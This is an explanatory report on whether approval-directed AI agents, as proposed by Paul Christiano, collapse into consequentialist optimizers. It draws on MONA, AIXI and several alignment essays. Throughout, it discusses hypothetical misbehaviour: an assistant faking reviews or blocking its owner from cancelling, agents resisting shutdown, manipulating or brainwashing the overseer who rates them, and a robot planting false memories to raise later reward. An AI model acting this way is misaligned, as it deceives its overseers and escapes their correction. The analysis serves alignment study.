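# Do approval-directed agents become consequentialist optimizers?

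## Approval, goals and the places where optimization can occur

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes, at each step, the action it expects its overseer to rate highest. The overseer can be a person, a group or an assisted process, such as a manager who works with several AI advisers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to agents that pursue a goal in the world. Doubts about whether it really is an alternative date from the proposal itself. People mostly approve of actions because of the results they expect, so an agent that predicts approval well would have to predict results well. Picking the most approved action might then be much the same as picking the action with the best results.

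Suppose the owner of a small shop asks two software assistants to raise sales. One of them ranks possible outcomes for the shop three months from now by sales, then works backwards from the best ones. Higher sales require more customers, more customers require better reviews, and better reviews can come from happier customers or from a few hundred fake accounts. The assistant opens the fake accounts if they cost less than making customers happier.

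The other assistant lists the actions it could take next, predicts how the owner would rate each one if she thought it over, and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. She would rate the fake accounts near zero, so it doesn't create them. It also rejects an odd pricing scheme if she would think it mad, even though the scheme would double her sales. But it does send a discount offer to customers who have stopped coming, because she would expect the offer to increase sales and so would rate it highly. On an ordinary day, an observer might not be able to tell the two assistants apart.

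### The terms

Much of the dispute borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train an agent on numerical feedback about what it does. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard definitions, which fit the shop as follows:

- A state, $s_t$, is the situation at step $t$: the stock, the prices, the mailing list.
- An action, $a_t$, is what the agent does in that state, such as sending the discount offer.
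- A policy is the rule that leads from states to actions: $a_t = \pi(s_t)$.
- A reward is a number for taking an action in a state, here the day's profit: $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$.
- The discount factor, $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count in the total: $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$
- The Q-function is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent can expect from taking an action now and acting well afterwards: $Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, \text{ then } \pi^*]$.

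Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. An agent can learn this policy without a model of how the shop works. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, estimates the Q-values from experience, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates the proof that these estimates converge to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

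Suppose the discount offer costs 10 today and brings in 100 tomorrow, with no later effects. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, sending the offer has a Q-value of $-10 + 0.9 \times 100 = 80$, against 0 for doing nothing, so the assistant sends it. With $\gamma = 0$, sending it has a Q-value of $-10$, so the assistant does nothing. Murphy calls an agent with $\gamma = 0$ completely myopic.

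If the owner, who foresees tomorrow's orders, adds a rating of 90 when the myopic assistant considers the offer, the sum is again 80 and the assistant sends the offer. The assistant's objective still covers only the present step, and the foresight comes from the owner. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method, developed at Google DeepMind, that is based on this separation between foresight from optimization and foresight from approval. Ordinary training aims for the action that maximizes $r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}[v(s_{t+1})]$, where $v$ is the reward still to come from the next state onward. MONA instead maximizes $r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)$, where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

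In the same notation, an approval-directed agent follows the rule $a_t = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[\text{approval}(s_t,a)]$, where "arg max" selects the action with the highest expected approval. An agent that ranks outcomes follows a rule of the same form, with the value of the predicted outcome in place of approval. Much of the suspicion about the proposal starts from this similarity.

### What a consequentialist optimizer is, and why people worry about it

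A consequentialist optimizer selects actions because it predicts they will bring about outcomes it ranks highly. This definition has three separable parts: a forecast of what each action leads to, a ranking of those results, and a choice that depends on both. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the narrow example of a chess program that searches far ahead and picks moves for their expected effect on the later board. Human planning crosses domains. For example, a person might choose a chess move to help win a tournament, then use the prize money to rent a car to fetch milk.

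In ethics, "consequentialism" instead refers to a family of theories about which acts are right. According to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, act-consequentialism holds that an act is right when no available alternative has a better-ranked outcome. A chess program has no theory of right action, though it picks moves by their results. A shopkeeper who thinks lying is wrong whatever the consequences can still plan next month's sales by working back from the results he wants.

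The same entry compares a theory on which lying is wrong because God forbids it with a rival that ranks outcomes only by whether the agent broke a commandment. Both theories condemn the same acts, but for different reasons. With a contrived enough ranking, one can also describe much machine behaviour as the pursuit of an outcome, so the definition above depends on why the system selected an action. Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, draws the boundary between preferences over future states of the world and all other preferences.

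Arbital calls a system pseudoconsequentialist if it produces well-aimed behaviour without forecasting outcomes. Spiders weave webs that catch prey because natural selection kept the spiders whose webs did so, and a program that learned the video game Pong may repeat moves that won before without representing what the paddle does. The difference between these systems and ones that forecast shows when circumstances change. Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two perfect tic-tac-toe players, one that computes its moves from the rules and one that looks them up in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the player that computes its moves adapts at once, while the one using the table loses to almost anybody.

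People worry about consequentialist optimizers because very different goals lead to the same instrumental subgoals, which are things useful for almost any purpose, such as resources, influence or staying switched on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the computer scientist Omohundro uses the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play once it is off, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown even if nobody programmed self-preservation into it. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he had argued that the same robot would also have reasons to acquire computing power, and money for chess books and tutors.

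The sales-ranking assistant is in a similar position. If the owner might cancel its campaign, and cancelling would lower sales, it can keep sales higher by preventing her from cancelling. How much a system acts on such incentives depends on how well it understands its surroundings and how far ahead its goals reach. Shah treats power-seeking as a consequence of long-term goals and denies that intelligence alone implies it. On this view, an agent could be capable without having the dangerous subgoals, and approval-directed agents are meant to be agents of this kind.

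### The objection and its four locations

Written out, the case against them has four premises:

1. Overseers rate actions by the consequences they expect.
2. An agent that training has made good at predicting those ratings therefore needs a model of consequences.
3. An agent that takes the action with the highest predicted rating therefore selects actions for their consequences.
4. A capable enough predictor may itself search for outcomes, as part of working out what the rating will be.

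If these premises all hold, an approval-directed agent either is a consequentialist optimizer or contains one. But each premise is about optimization in a different place, and the strength and aim of that optimization can differ from place to place.

If overseers rate actions by their expected consequences, the optimization occurs in the overseer's judgement. When the owner compares a discount offer with a new window display by imagining the takings from each, she is reasoning as a consequentialist, with ordinary human ability and for whatever ends she cares about. A short note titled *Implicit consequentialism* takes this as the best case for the whole approach: a machine that does exactly what its user would tell it to do is as consequentialist as the user, but it adds no new goal to the world. Real people rate actions this way only some of the time. The owner might mark down a misleading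 email on sight, without estimating its effect on her reputation.

That note also concedes that the system "may be optimizing internally, and is itself optimized". The second half refers to training. Developers usually train an agent to predict ratings by adjusting it until its predictions match overseers' ratings, which amounts to searching through possible agents for one that fits. Where ratings follow expected sales, the search favours agents that keep track of sales, but it need not produce an agent that models how sales come about. An agent using the rule "she likes offers to lapsed customers" may predict the owner's ratings well for months, then fail in the week when she runs out of stock. So the premise is more plausible for varied and unfamiliar decisions than for routine ones.

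The agent can also optimize when it chooses among actions. How hard it optimizes depends on how many candidates it compares and how finely it can distinguish them. If it compares five draft emails, the one with the highest predicted rating is probably decent, but if it compares a billion, the winner may be the one that best exploits the owner's blind spots. Arbital's *In defense of maximization* describes actions designed for the overseer to misunderstand and, at the extreme, a proposed action that takes over her computer, including the approval signal, as soon as she views it. The essay still defends maximization, partly on the ground that overseers approve of actions and not of consequences. In choosing an action, the agent aims for a high rating, which it can get without increasing sales or doing anything the owner would want if she were better informed. An agent that gets a high rating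 by fooling her has optimized something, though perhaps not the consequences the premise refers to.

The last premise is about the computation inside the agent. To predict how a skilled owner would rate a pricing plan after a week of thought, a predictor may have to work through much of the pricing problem itself. Arbital similarly argues that a machine that imitates a human planner must represent the planning somewhere. Representing a search for good outcomes is not the same as having a goal of one's own. The more troubling possibility is a learned optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for actions or plans that score well on some internal objective, because that objective could differ from the owner's rating.

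Issa Rice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, sorts the scepticism into two kinds that correspond to these last two locations. Sceptics of the first kind argue that approval is still a score to maximize, which creates the usual incentive to trick whoever gives it. Sceptics of the second kind argue that the best way to predict an overseer may involve creating consequentialists inside the agent, which could eventually overpower the approval-directed layer around them.

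Because optimization can occur in different places, a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged. If the owner rates actions more carefully, her judgement improves, but this doesn't rule out an unwanted search inside the predictor. A shorter list of candidate actions limits how much the agent can exploit her mistakes, but it may not change how training shapes the predictor.

### Modelling outcomes, selecting for them, and whose ranking counts

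Arguments about approval-directed agents also tend to run together three questions about the agent's relation to outcomes.

Modeling outcomes is separate from selecting actions. A sales forecaster models outcomes but selects no action, while Shah's table player selects excellent moves and models nothing. Evidence that an agent understands the effects of its actions therefore does not by itself show that it chooses actions for those effects. Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent trained by their method may "know" how to carry out an undetectable trick over several steps and still not choose it, because the rewards of later steps do not affect its current choice.

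Whether the agent selects actions for their outcomes is a separate question, which the shop example can test. Suppose the assistant forecasts that a garish advertisement will raise sales but that the owner will rate it low. If the assistant drops the advertisement, it is choosing by the rating. But suppose the owner would accept either of two tasteful advertisements and would give a higher rating to the one she expects to sell more. The assistant picks that one, so expected sales determine its choice through her judgement. Such an agent selects for outcomes to the extent that its overseer does.

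The two assistants also differ in whose ranking of outcomes they use. The sales-ranking assistant works from a target that somebody wrote down, which may omit nearly everything else the owner values. The approval-directed assistant uses the owner's ranking, but its actions can change her mind, so "her ranking" could mean the one she has now or the one she will have later. Byrnes discusses this distinction, which he takes from Abram Demski, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). IDA is a training scheme that Christiano developed for such agents. An agent that maximizes the evaluation a person will eventually give has a reason to deceive or manipulate that person. An agent that judges its plans by the person's present judgement will generally give "brainwash her" a low score, because she objects to it now, whatever she would say afterwards. But no owner could inspect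 every plan an assistant considers, so the assistant has to rely on a learned substitute for her judgement, and Byrnes considers what happens when the substitute and the owner disagree an unsolved problem.

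## 2014: Christiano's proposal and the objection he raised himself

Christiano published the proposal on 1 December 2014, in an essay now also available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. Most people who worried about advanced AI at the time expected capable machines to pursue goals, and asked how to make those goals agreeable to humans. Christiano asked whether a machine could do the same useful work without pursuing a goal. His essay describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh.

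### Arthur's procedure

Like the shop assistant that followed its owner's predicted ratings, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh seldom actually rates anything. Arthur predicts his ratings, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, even when he isn't working.

How Arthur makes the prediction depends on the technology available, and Christiano works through three cases. In the easy case, Arthur has a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. Arthur asks it how Hugh would rate the action on a scale from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Christiano keeps the time short because someone who reflected for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide that he was living in a simulation. A few hours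 of thought should not change him much.

A system at the other extreme can assign probabilities only to exact mathematical statements, so somebody has to define Hugh's considered approval as an algorithm. Christiano had written such definitions but was hesitant about them.

In the remaining case Arthur has no description of approval and learns it from examples. It keeps a probabilistic model of its observations and of a function $\text{approval}_T(a)$ for each time step $T$. Each step then runs like this:

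- Arthur takes the action with the highest expected $\text{approval}_T(a)$.
- The step counter goes up by one, and Arthur records what its sensors show.
- Hugh may, if he likes, enter a rating for any action at any step, including actions that Arthur did not take.
- Arthur updates its model.

Because Hugh can enter ratings after the event, a clever Arthur will eventually learn that "approval" means whatever rating Hugh enters later. Christiano says Arthur would make no effort to influence that rating, even though it seems to have a reason to, and he explains why by contrasting Arthur with AIXI.

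### Why Arthur is not AIXI

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes an agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has perceived so far and acts to maximize its expected total future reward, $r_k + \dots + r_m$. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it serves as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still uses the theory of universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. If AIXI's reward comes from a person, it has a reason to influence that person. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) reports that Hutter himself discussed the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten the people who reward it.

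One reader of Christiano's essay thought that Arthur closely resembled an AIXI that maximizes only its next reward. Such an agent would gain nothing from a long campaign of manipulation, but it would still take over the rating terminal if it could do so in one step.

Christiano answered that an action can affect approval in two ways, because Hugh rates the action and the action may also change how he rates things. AIXI takes both effects into account, and Arthur only the first. In Christiano's example, action X causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. To use made-up numbers, suppose an uninfluenced Hugh would give X 0.5 and Y 0.6. The short-sighted AIXI would receive a reward of 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, so it does X. Arthur compares ratings given by Hugh in the same state, which are 0.5 and 0.6 if nobody has influenced him, or 0.7 and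 0.8 if somebody has, so Arthur does Y in either case. This comparison requires ratings for actions Arthur did not take, so the procedure lets Hugh enter them.

There is a gap in this protection, and Christiano conceded it. Which Hugh will enter the ratings depends partly on what Arthur does, so Arthur has to predict its own behaviour. Suppose one available action, "hack", would convert Hugh to an alien set of values. Again with made-up numbers, the real Hugh rates hacking at 0 and doing nothing at 0.6, while a hacked Hugh would rate hacking at 1 and doing nothing at 0. If Arthur gives probability $p$ to the ratings coming from a hacked Hugh, the expected ratings are:

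$$\text{nothing: } 0.6(1-p) \qquad \text{hack: } p$$

At $p = 0.05$, doing nothing scores 0.57 and hacking scores 0.05. At $p = 0.5$, hacking scores 0.5 and doing nothing scores 0.3. Arthur therefore leaves Hugh alone if it expects to, and has a reason to hack him if it expects to do that, so either expectation can be self-fulfilling. An outsider could exploit the same loop. If Arthur expects an intruder to enter ratings later, those ratings can influence its behaviour now, and that change in behaviour could let the intruder in.

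Christiano said it was hard to know which way such an agent would go. He put more weight on two other precautions, which were to keep each action too small to contain a whole takeover and to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. The claim of "no effort to manipulate" is therefore too strong for the procedure as he first wrote it, though the incentive to manipulate is weaker than AIXI's. He wouldn't have used this version in a high-stakes situation anyway.

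### The lesser of two abilities

Taking only the actions Hugh would rate highly has an obvious drawback, because a chess program should play good moves whether or not its owner can see why they are good. Christiano accepts that Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of the two is less capable. Arthur will choose actions Hugh would not have rated highly if it predicts him badly, and even if it predicts him perfectly, it will play chess poorly if he is a weak player.

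Christiano mostly answers by suggesting ways to make Hugh a better overseer. The hypothetical Hugh can think for much longer than would be practical for the real Hugh, and can have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Arthur can advise Hugh on how to oversee better, or oversee a more capable successor. Hugh can also rate smaller decisions. In chess, he could rate the program's choices about which lines of play to explore instead of its final move. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions each second, and the hypothetical Hugh thinks hard about each of them, the whole system could play far better than Hugh does.

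Under this last idea, the limit applies to each decision but not to the system those decisions make up. Christiano acknowledges that a system composed of overseen parts may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and calls this "a feature, not a bug". But it also weakens the assurance that Hugh would approve of what the system does, because he could approve of a step in the search without approving of the move it leads to.

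The limit also doesn't protect Hugh from his own mistakes. If Arthur predicts that Hugh would rate a plan highly, it will choose that plan even when it can tell the plan is bad.

In 2014, Christiano was "cautiously optimistic" that approval-directed agents could be about as useful as goal-directed ones. Later writers took the potential loss of usefulness more seriously. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, lists it as a main problem with these agents, since systems that plan ahead have obvious advantages. Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and comes up with a plan that depends on a concept its overseer has never heard of. A learned imitation of that overseer has no way to evaluate the plan.

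In return, he hoped for milder failures. If Hugh rated actions carelessly out of apathy, Arthur would behave carelessly too, and someone would soon notice. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake and, generally, to preserve that goal. Arthur has no such reason of its own. It acts to stay approval-directed or switched on only if Hugh would approve of those actions. This is how the design is supposed to avoid the instrumental subgoals that make consequentialist optimizers worrying.

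### Hugh rates by consequences

In his essay, Christiano tells Hugh to rate action *a* higher than action *b* if Hugh expects *a* to have better consequences. So the first premise of the objection, that overseers rate actions by the consequences they expect, is part of the proposal.

A reader pressed the point at the time, arguing that people hardly ever approve of an action in itself, only of an action in a situation that serves some purpose. If Arthur proposes to move its foot a little to the left, Hugh can think about it for hours without finding any particular meaning in it, even if it is the first step in walking across the room to release a "nanovirus". He thought Christiano had moved the whole difficulty of specifying human values somewhere else.

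Christiano agreed with much of this. He accepted that Hugh must reason about how well actions serve Hugh's goals, and that the agent must reason about those judgements, or at least generalize from them. He wanted to move the difficulty into the agent's predictions. He argued that nobody would then have to write the values down, and that a poor prediction would do less harm than a poorly written goal. This argument is about how the agent fails, and it does not refute the objection's premise.

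Christiano's example of a bridge shows how much information about consequences the ratings have to contain. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for sure whether it will. Christiano's only ratings for the example are 1 for the best action and 0 for the rest, so the detour and its scores in this table are invented.

| How Hugh rates | Action | If the bridge would hold (99%) | If it would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
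|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best action scores 1 | Drive across | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Take the detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings reflect the stakes | Drive across | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Take the detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

If only the best action scores 1, Arthur drives, because driving is very probably the best action and a needless detour scores as badly as a fatal collapse. If the ratings reflect the stakes, the detour loses 0.005 for certain and driving loses 0.01 in expectation, so Arthur takes the detour. If Hugh had rated the detour at 0.98, Arthur would have driven. Hugh's ratings therefore have to reflect how bad a collapse is relative to a delay, as well as rank the two actions correctly.

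The problem arises because Hugh knows more than Arthur. If Hugh also put the risk at 1%, he would presumably judge the detour best and give it a 1, and Arthur would take it. Hindsight was supposed to make Hugh a better overseer, but here it makes the simplest way of scoring fail. Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to rate actions by what was best given what Arthur knew, so that driving across gets a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies.

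If Hugh's ratings reflect the utilities of outcomes, then for a choice like this one

$$\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[\text{approval}(a)] = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{Hugh}}(\text{outcome of } a)].$$

At the bridge, Arthur behaves just as a consequentialist optimizer with Hugh's values would. The two behave differently when Arthur foresees something that Hugh would miss, or when an action would change what Hugh approves of.

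### Goals inside the predictor

Christiano also raised the objection that an "apparently approval-directed decision-maker may have goals after all, on the inside," because of how it makes its predictions. To predict Hugh's rating for driving across the bridge, Arthur might look up the inspection records or calculate the load. If it does the calculation because this will make the prediction more accurate, it is choosing an internal action for its result.

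Christiano replies that Arthur's internal decisions could be approval-directed too. Arthur would then look up the inspection records because Hugh would rate that step highly. Christiano argues that if Hugh's judgements are coherent, a series of steps that Hugh rates highly leads to overall behaviour that Hugh would approve of, just as a series of steps chosen to maximize some quantity leads to behaviour that maximizes it.

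Christiano thinks the result could be better than maximizing Hugh's approval. Hugh will rate some bad actions highly because he does not understand them, and an agent that maximizes approval might find those actions. An agent that is approval-directed on the inside would not look for them, because Hugh would not approve of the search.

But the reply risks a regress. To decide whether Hugh would approve of a calculation, Arthur has to do another calculation, which would also need Hugh's approval. Even asking the question means moving data between the computer's registers.

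Christiano answers that an agent can't use approval to decide every step of its computation, and that the same is true of goals. Even a goal-directed program moves data from register A to register B because that is the next instruction, without working out how the move will serve its goal. At a higher level, an agent can follow heuristics without thinking about why they work. Somebody chose them, or some process learned them, because they tend to lead to the goal or to approved actions. In many cases, perhaps most, the two kinds of agent would use the same heuristics.

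Christiano gives an example from his own programming. He had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of an optimization, using a simple rule that performed poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label. The function would then use whichever method he would say to use, and could request more labels from him when the prediction was uncertain.

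In the programming example, this moves the goal to a harmless place rather than removing it. Christiano wants the optimization to run well and picks the labels with that in mind, while the function only predicts the labels. The optimization for results happens in the overseer's judgement, which is where the proposal puts it. But if nobody labels the internal steps and training shapes them according to how well the whole system scores, then training selects for results, and whatever it produces might do so as well.

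Christiano describes such a case in another essay, *Optimization and goals*, on Arbital. He imagines a robot controlled by two learned functions. The first picks an action based on the robot's memory, and the second updates the memory after each observation. Training adjusts both to maximize the sum of the overseer's ratings over time. The first function cannot plan, since it only maps each memory state to the most approved action. But a memory is useful only later, so a good update function has to predict which facts the robot will need and keep those, which means it selects memories for their long-term effect on approval.

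During training this does no harm, because the robot's experiences are recordings and nothing it remembers can change them. Once the robot is in use, its memories affect its actions, which affect what happens next. A capable enough update function might then learn to store a false memory that the user asked the robot to write something down. The robot gets a low rating for writing the note but earns better ratings later, because the note keeps reminding it of a useful fact. In an example that Christiano calls facetious, the robot falsely "remembers" a request to build another AI devoted to maximizing its future reward.

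This is a thought experiment about a network far more capable than any that existed then, so it gives no evidence that real networks behave this way. Christiano was unsure whether such behaviour would appear before or after human-level performance. The thought experiment does show that internal approval-direction would take extra work. One remedy he considered was to update the memory in whatever way the overseer would most approve of, but engineers would then have to work out how the system should store its knowledge. He thought this might be a serious problem, though perhaps a manageable one.

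There is also an argument that a goal inside a predictor could be harmless. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter examine a 2008 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that closely resembles the worry about Arthur. Yudkowsky argued that very good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about, and that those choices serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve for an agent that first takes control of humanity, so he concluded that the part of the predictor that directs its attention would try to do that.

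Cohen and Hutter accept that there might be an attention-directing part but deny that it would act on the world. To choose between thoughts, it needs a model of what its choices do. So far, those choices have affected only the computation it is running in. A model limited to that computation explains its experience as well as one in which its choices affect the outside world, and is much simpler. The attention-directing part would therefore have no reason to model the world as something it could influence.

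Their argument is about systems that imitate people, but it seems to apply equally well to an Arthur that makes each prediction from scratch. It applies less well to the robot with a memory, because what that robot stores today changes what it does and sees tomorrow, so its experience would start to favour the more complicated model. Much therefore depends on whether the parts that choose thoughts ever observe their own effects on the world.

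Christiano remained less sure of internal approval-direction than of any other part of the scheme. In the essay he listed three big concerns, and thought the most important was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He told a reader that approval-directed parts might produce approval-directed behaviour less reliably than goal-directed parts produce goal-directed behaviour. In 2015 he tried to make the idea more concrete by describing how such an agent might be organized.

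### The retraction on black-box search

In 2014 Christiano thought that one way of building AI probably could not produce approval-directed agents at all. This was black-box search, in which developers try out many possible agents, measure how each behaves, and keep the ones that do well without understanding how they work inside. He saw three difficulties:

- Data about what people approve of is scarce.
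- The developers have no control over the agent's internal behaviour, which the search would probably have optimized for one goal, namely a high score on whatever measure of "approval-directedness" they used.
- An agent that maximizes approval in the test cases need not do so elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction and humans do not reliably maximize it.

He pointed out that the first and last of these would also be problems for anyone trying to give an agent a good goal. The middle one bears directly on the question of this report, because it describes a learned optimizer whose objective is a high score. Christiano was somewhat reassured because he thought people were unlikely to build a complete agent this way, and more likely to use such a search to build components, such as a network that recognizes objects.

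In a note he later added to the essay, apparently before the end of 2016, he wrote that he no longer agreed with this section. He felt that approval-directed agents could probably be built from powerful black-box search or from stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small corrections. His main priority had become either to handle this setting or to understand exactly what the obstacle was. In a second note, he wrote that he now believed the approach could target systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, and that of his three cases, this was most like learning from examples.

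In the notes, Christiano states his new view but doesn't argue against the three difficulties, so a reader who found them persuasive in 2014 is given no reason to change their mind. His new view also makes the proposal depend more on the version he had been least comfortable with, in which Arthur might hack Hugh because it expects to. The 2025 experiments on approval training used neural networks trained in this general way.

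### Searching for something Hugh will approve

One objection applies even if the agent has no hidden goals and makes no faulty predictions. When Christiano republished the essay in 2018, a reader imagined a computer with unlimited power and an atom-by-atom scan of Hugh. For every possible action, the computer shows a copy of the simulated Hugh a detailed description and gives him a dial to indicate his approval. It then takes the action with the highest reading. The reader argued that some descriptions will brainwash Hugh into turning the dial all the way up, and that the search will find one.

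Byrnes's answer to brainwashing is that an agent should judge its plans by what the overseer thinks now. This does not quite answer the 2018 objection. In 2026 he supported it with an example: someone who admires Hugh for his honesty usually won't trick Hugh into thinking they are honest, even if they are sure they would get away with it, because they imagine Hugh being appalled by the plan now. That rules out plans that would corrupt Hugh later, but in the 2018 objection the description corrupts the imagined Hugh while he is reading it.

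One reply was that the computer finds such a thing only if it searches over whole sequences of actions and asks for approval of each sequence. Suppose Arthur is writing a 1,000-character message using 26 letters and the space. There are about $10^{1431}$ possible messages, and some may well affect a reader in strange ways. If Arthur instead chooses one character at a time, Hugh rates 27 options at each step, or 27,000 in all, and it is hard to see how a single character could brainwash anyone. But smaller actions mean less by themselves, as with the proposal to move a foot. Hugh can rate a "t" only by thinking about the message it might begin, so he has to supply more of the foresight himself.

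Another reply was that the brainwashing sequence does its damage when Hugh reads the description, and would have no bad consequences when carried out. This is only partly reassuring, because an action selected because its description overwhelmed Hugh has no connection with what he wants. The action might be harmless, but the selection process doesn't ensure that.

Another reader pointed to the line in which Arthur loops over every action and takes the one with the highest expected answer, and asked whether this wasn't the goal-direction that Christiano wanted to avoid. A reader in 2014 had already worried about hypnosis and brainwashing, and was told that trouble arises only if there is a goal-directed level beneath the lowest approval-directed one. The unlimited computer has such a level, because it loops over all descriptions whether or not Hugh would approve of it doing so. Hugh would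 probably refuse, if asked first, to have his copies read every possible text.

Another process then has to propose the actions for Hugh to rate. The 2018 replies recommended that Hugh be smarter than that process, but conceded that even a stupid process will find actions he misjudges if it searches far enough.

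## 2015 to 2016: How the agent is organized inside and how hard it searches

Christiano's 2015 essay *Abstract approval-direction* reduces the proposal to one rule. The agent picks the action $a$ that maximizes $V(a)$, the extent to which its human operator (the overseer) would consider that action good "upon reflection". Christiano compares this agent with a goal-directed one that maximizes a utility function $U$ over outcomes.

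Christiano thought $V$ would be much easier to define than $U$. To judge a whole possible future, which might run for billions of years, an operator would first have to settle what kind of society she wants and become far wiser than anyone is now. To judge an action, she needs to know only what the agent knows. Suppose an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The operator can judge the choice without knowing where the diamond is, by working out which box is more likely to hold it given the agent's evidence and thinking time.

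He also thought this agent would be robust to its designers' mistakes about rational choice. A utility maximizer might conclude that it should take apart its user's brain to learn her preferences more exactly. The user would obviously object, so the plan gets a low $V$, whatever theory of decision-making or probability led to it.

This assumes that some machinery can find the action with the highest $V$. Christiano calls such machinery an optimizer. It takes a description of a function $f$ and returns an $x$ for which $f(x)$ is high. He says that building one encompasses "the entire AI problem". The optimizer also has to make many decisions of its own before it returns anything.

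### What the internal steps are for

Before the shop assistant sends an email, it decides which records to look up, which drafts to consider and when to stop. Christiano describes two ways to organize such decisions. In one, every internal step serves the final action, so the system picks the step $a_i$ that leads to the highest $V(a)$:

$$a_i = \arg\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid \text{step } i \text{ is } x]$$

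The other is the internal approval-direction he had suggested in 2014, now with a separate approval function $V_i$ to rank the options at each step:

$$a_i = \arg\max_{x}\ V_i(x)$$

Suppose the assistant could read the owner's private messages to learn which phrases flatter her. If every step serves $V(a)$, it reads them, because the resulting email will get a higher rating. If the step has its own $V_i$, the assistant predicts that she would rate reading her messages poorly, so it doesn't read them. Christiano adds that designers could define $a$ to include everything the system does, including its internal decisions, and then the snooping would lower $V(a)$ too.

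He preferred the version with a $V_i$ for each step, to the extent that anyone could build it. But the functions $V_i$ aren't readily available. Backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each part of a neural network, can stand in for them because it applies simple rules about how each internal step affects the final score. If those rules are too crude to capture what $V_i$ should contain, the system may still end up optimizing for $V(a)$ at every step.

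Christiano concedes that such a system has "basically the same" internal organization as a goal-directed agent, but he denies that this does much harm. The internal goal is a high $V$ for the action now under consideration. A mistaken idea of goal-directed reasoning could cause a disaster only if it led to irreversible trouble while the system was choosing that one action, which he finds mostly implausible. If the mistake produced a bad proposal, the proposal would score badly and the system would choose something else.

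Christiano himself offered one possible counterexample. An outsider might extort a component of the agent, such as the unit that manages its memory, by running many copies of it in settings that reward forgetting a critical fact. If the unit can't distinguish those settings from the real agent, and the copies vastly outnumber the original, forgetting has the higher expected score, so the real agent loses the fact. Christiano didn't take extortion very seriously as a threat to the agent as a whole, and he took this internal version even less seriously.

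His defence is reasonable for small actions but weakens as actions get larger. If "run the spring campaign" counts as one action, months of internal decisions all serve a single $V(a)$, which leaves plenty of time for something irreversible to happen. The defence also assumes that bad proposals score badly. That is nearly true by definition for $V$, the operator's considered judgement, but a real agent has only an estimate of $V$, which can be wrong about the proposals that matter most.

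Critics objected that the approach only moves the problem, either into the agent's internal organization or into the definition of $V$. Christiano replied that anyone building a goal-directed agent has to solve precisely analogous problems, and that a better theory of rational agency would not help much with them. Specifying who "the user" is, for instance, mostly requires understanding how machines learn concepts. This is a fair defence against the claim that approval direction is worse than goal direction, but it does not refute the objection that the approach only moves the problem. By his own account, the agent may well optimize for a result within each action, and its safety then depends on how short that action is and how accurately the agent estimates approval.

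### How good the estimate has to be

Christiano thought an agent could work from a poor estimate of what its user wants. He argued that an approval-directed agent, like the closely related agents that imitate their users or learn their users' short-term preferences, needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they wouldn't approve of its killing them. He pictured the correct interpretation of human preferences at the bottom of a massive crater, surrounded by interpretations that are good enough. In his view, an agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do and refrain from manipulating her, and those habits will eventually correct its other errors.

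In a comment, Christiano reported an objection from Yudkowsky. A machine that learns to predict human approval might settle on the neat generalization that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility. It would then have to fill in the details, such as which utility function to use and how to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and it would get some of them slightly wrong. Because of those errors, the action it rates best might be one that kills the user, and it would predict that she approves.

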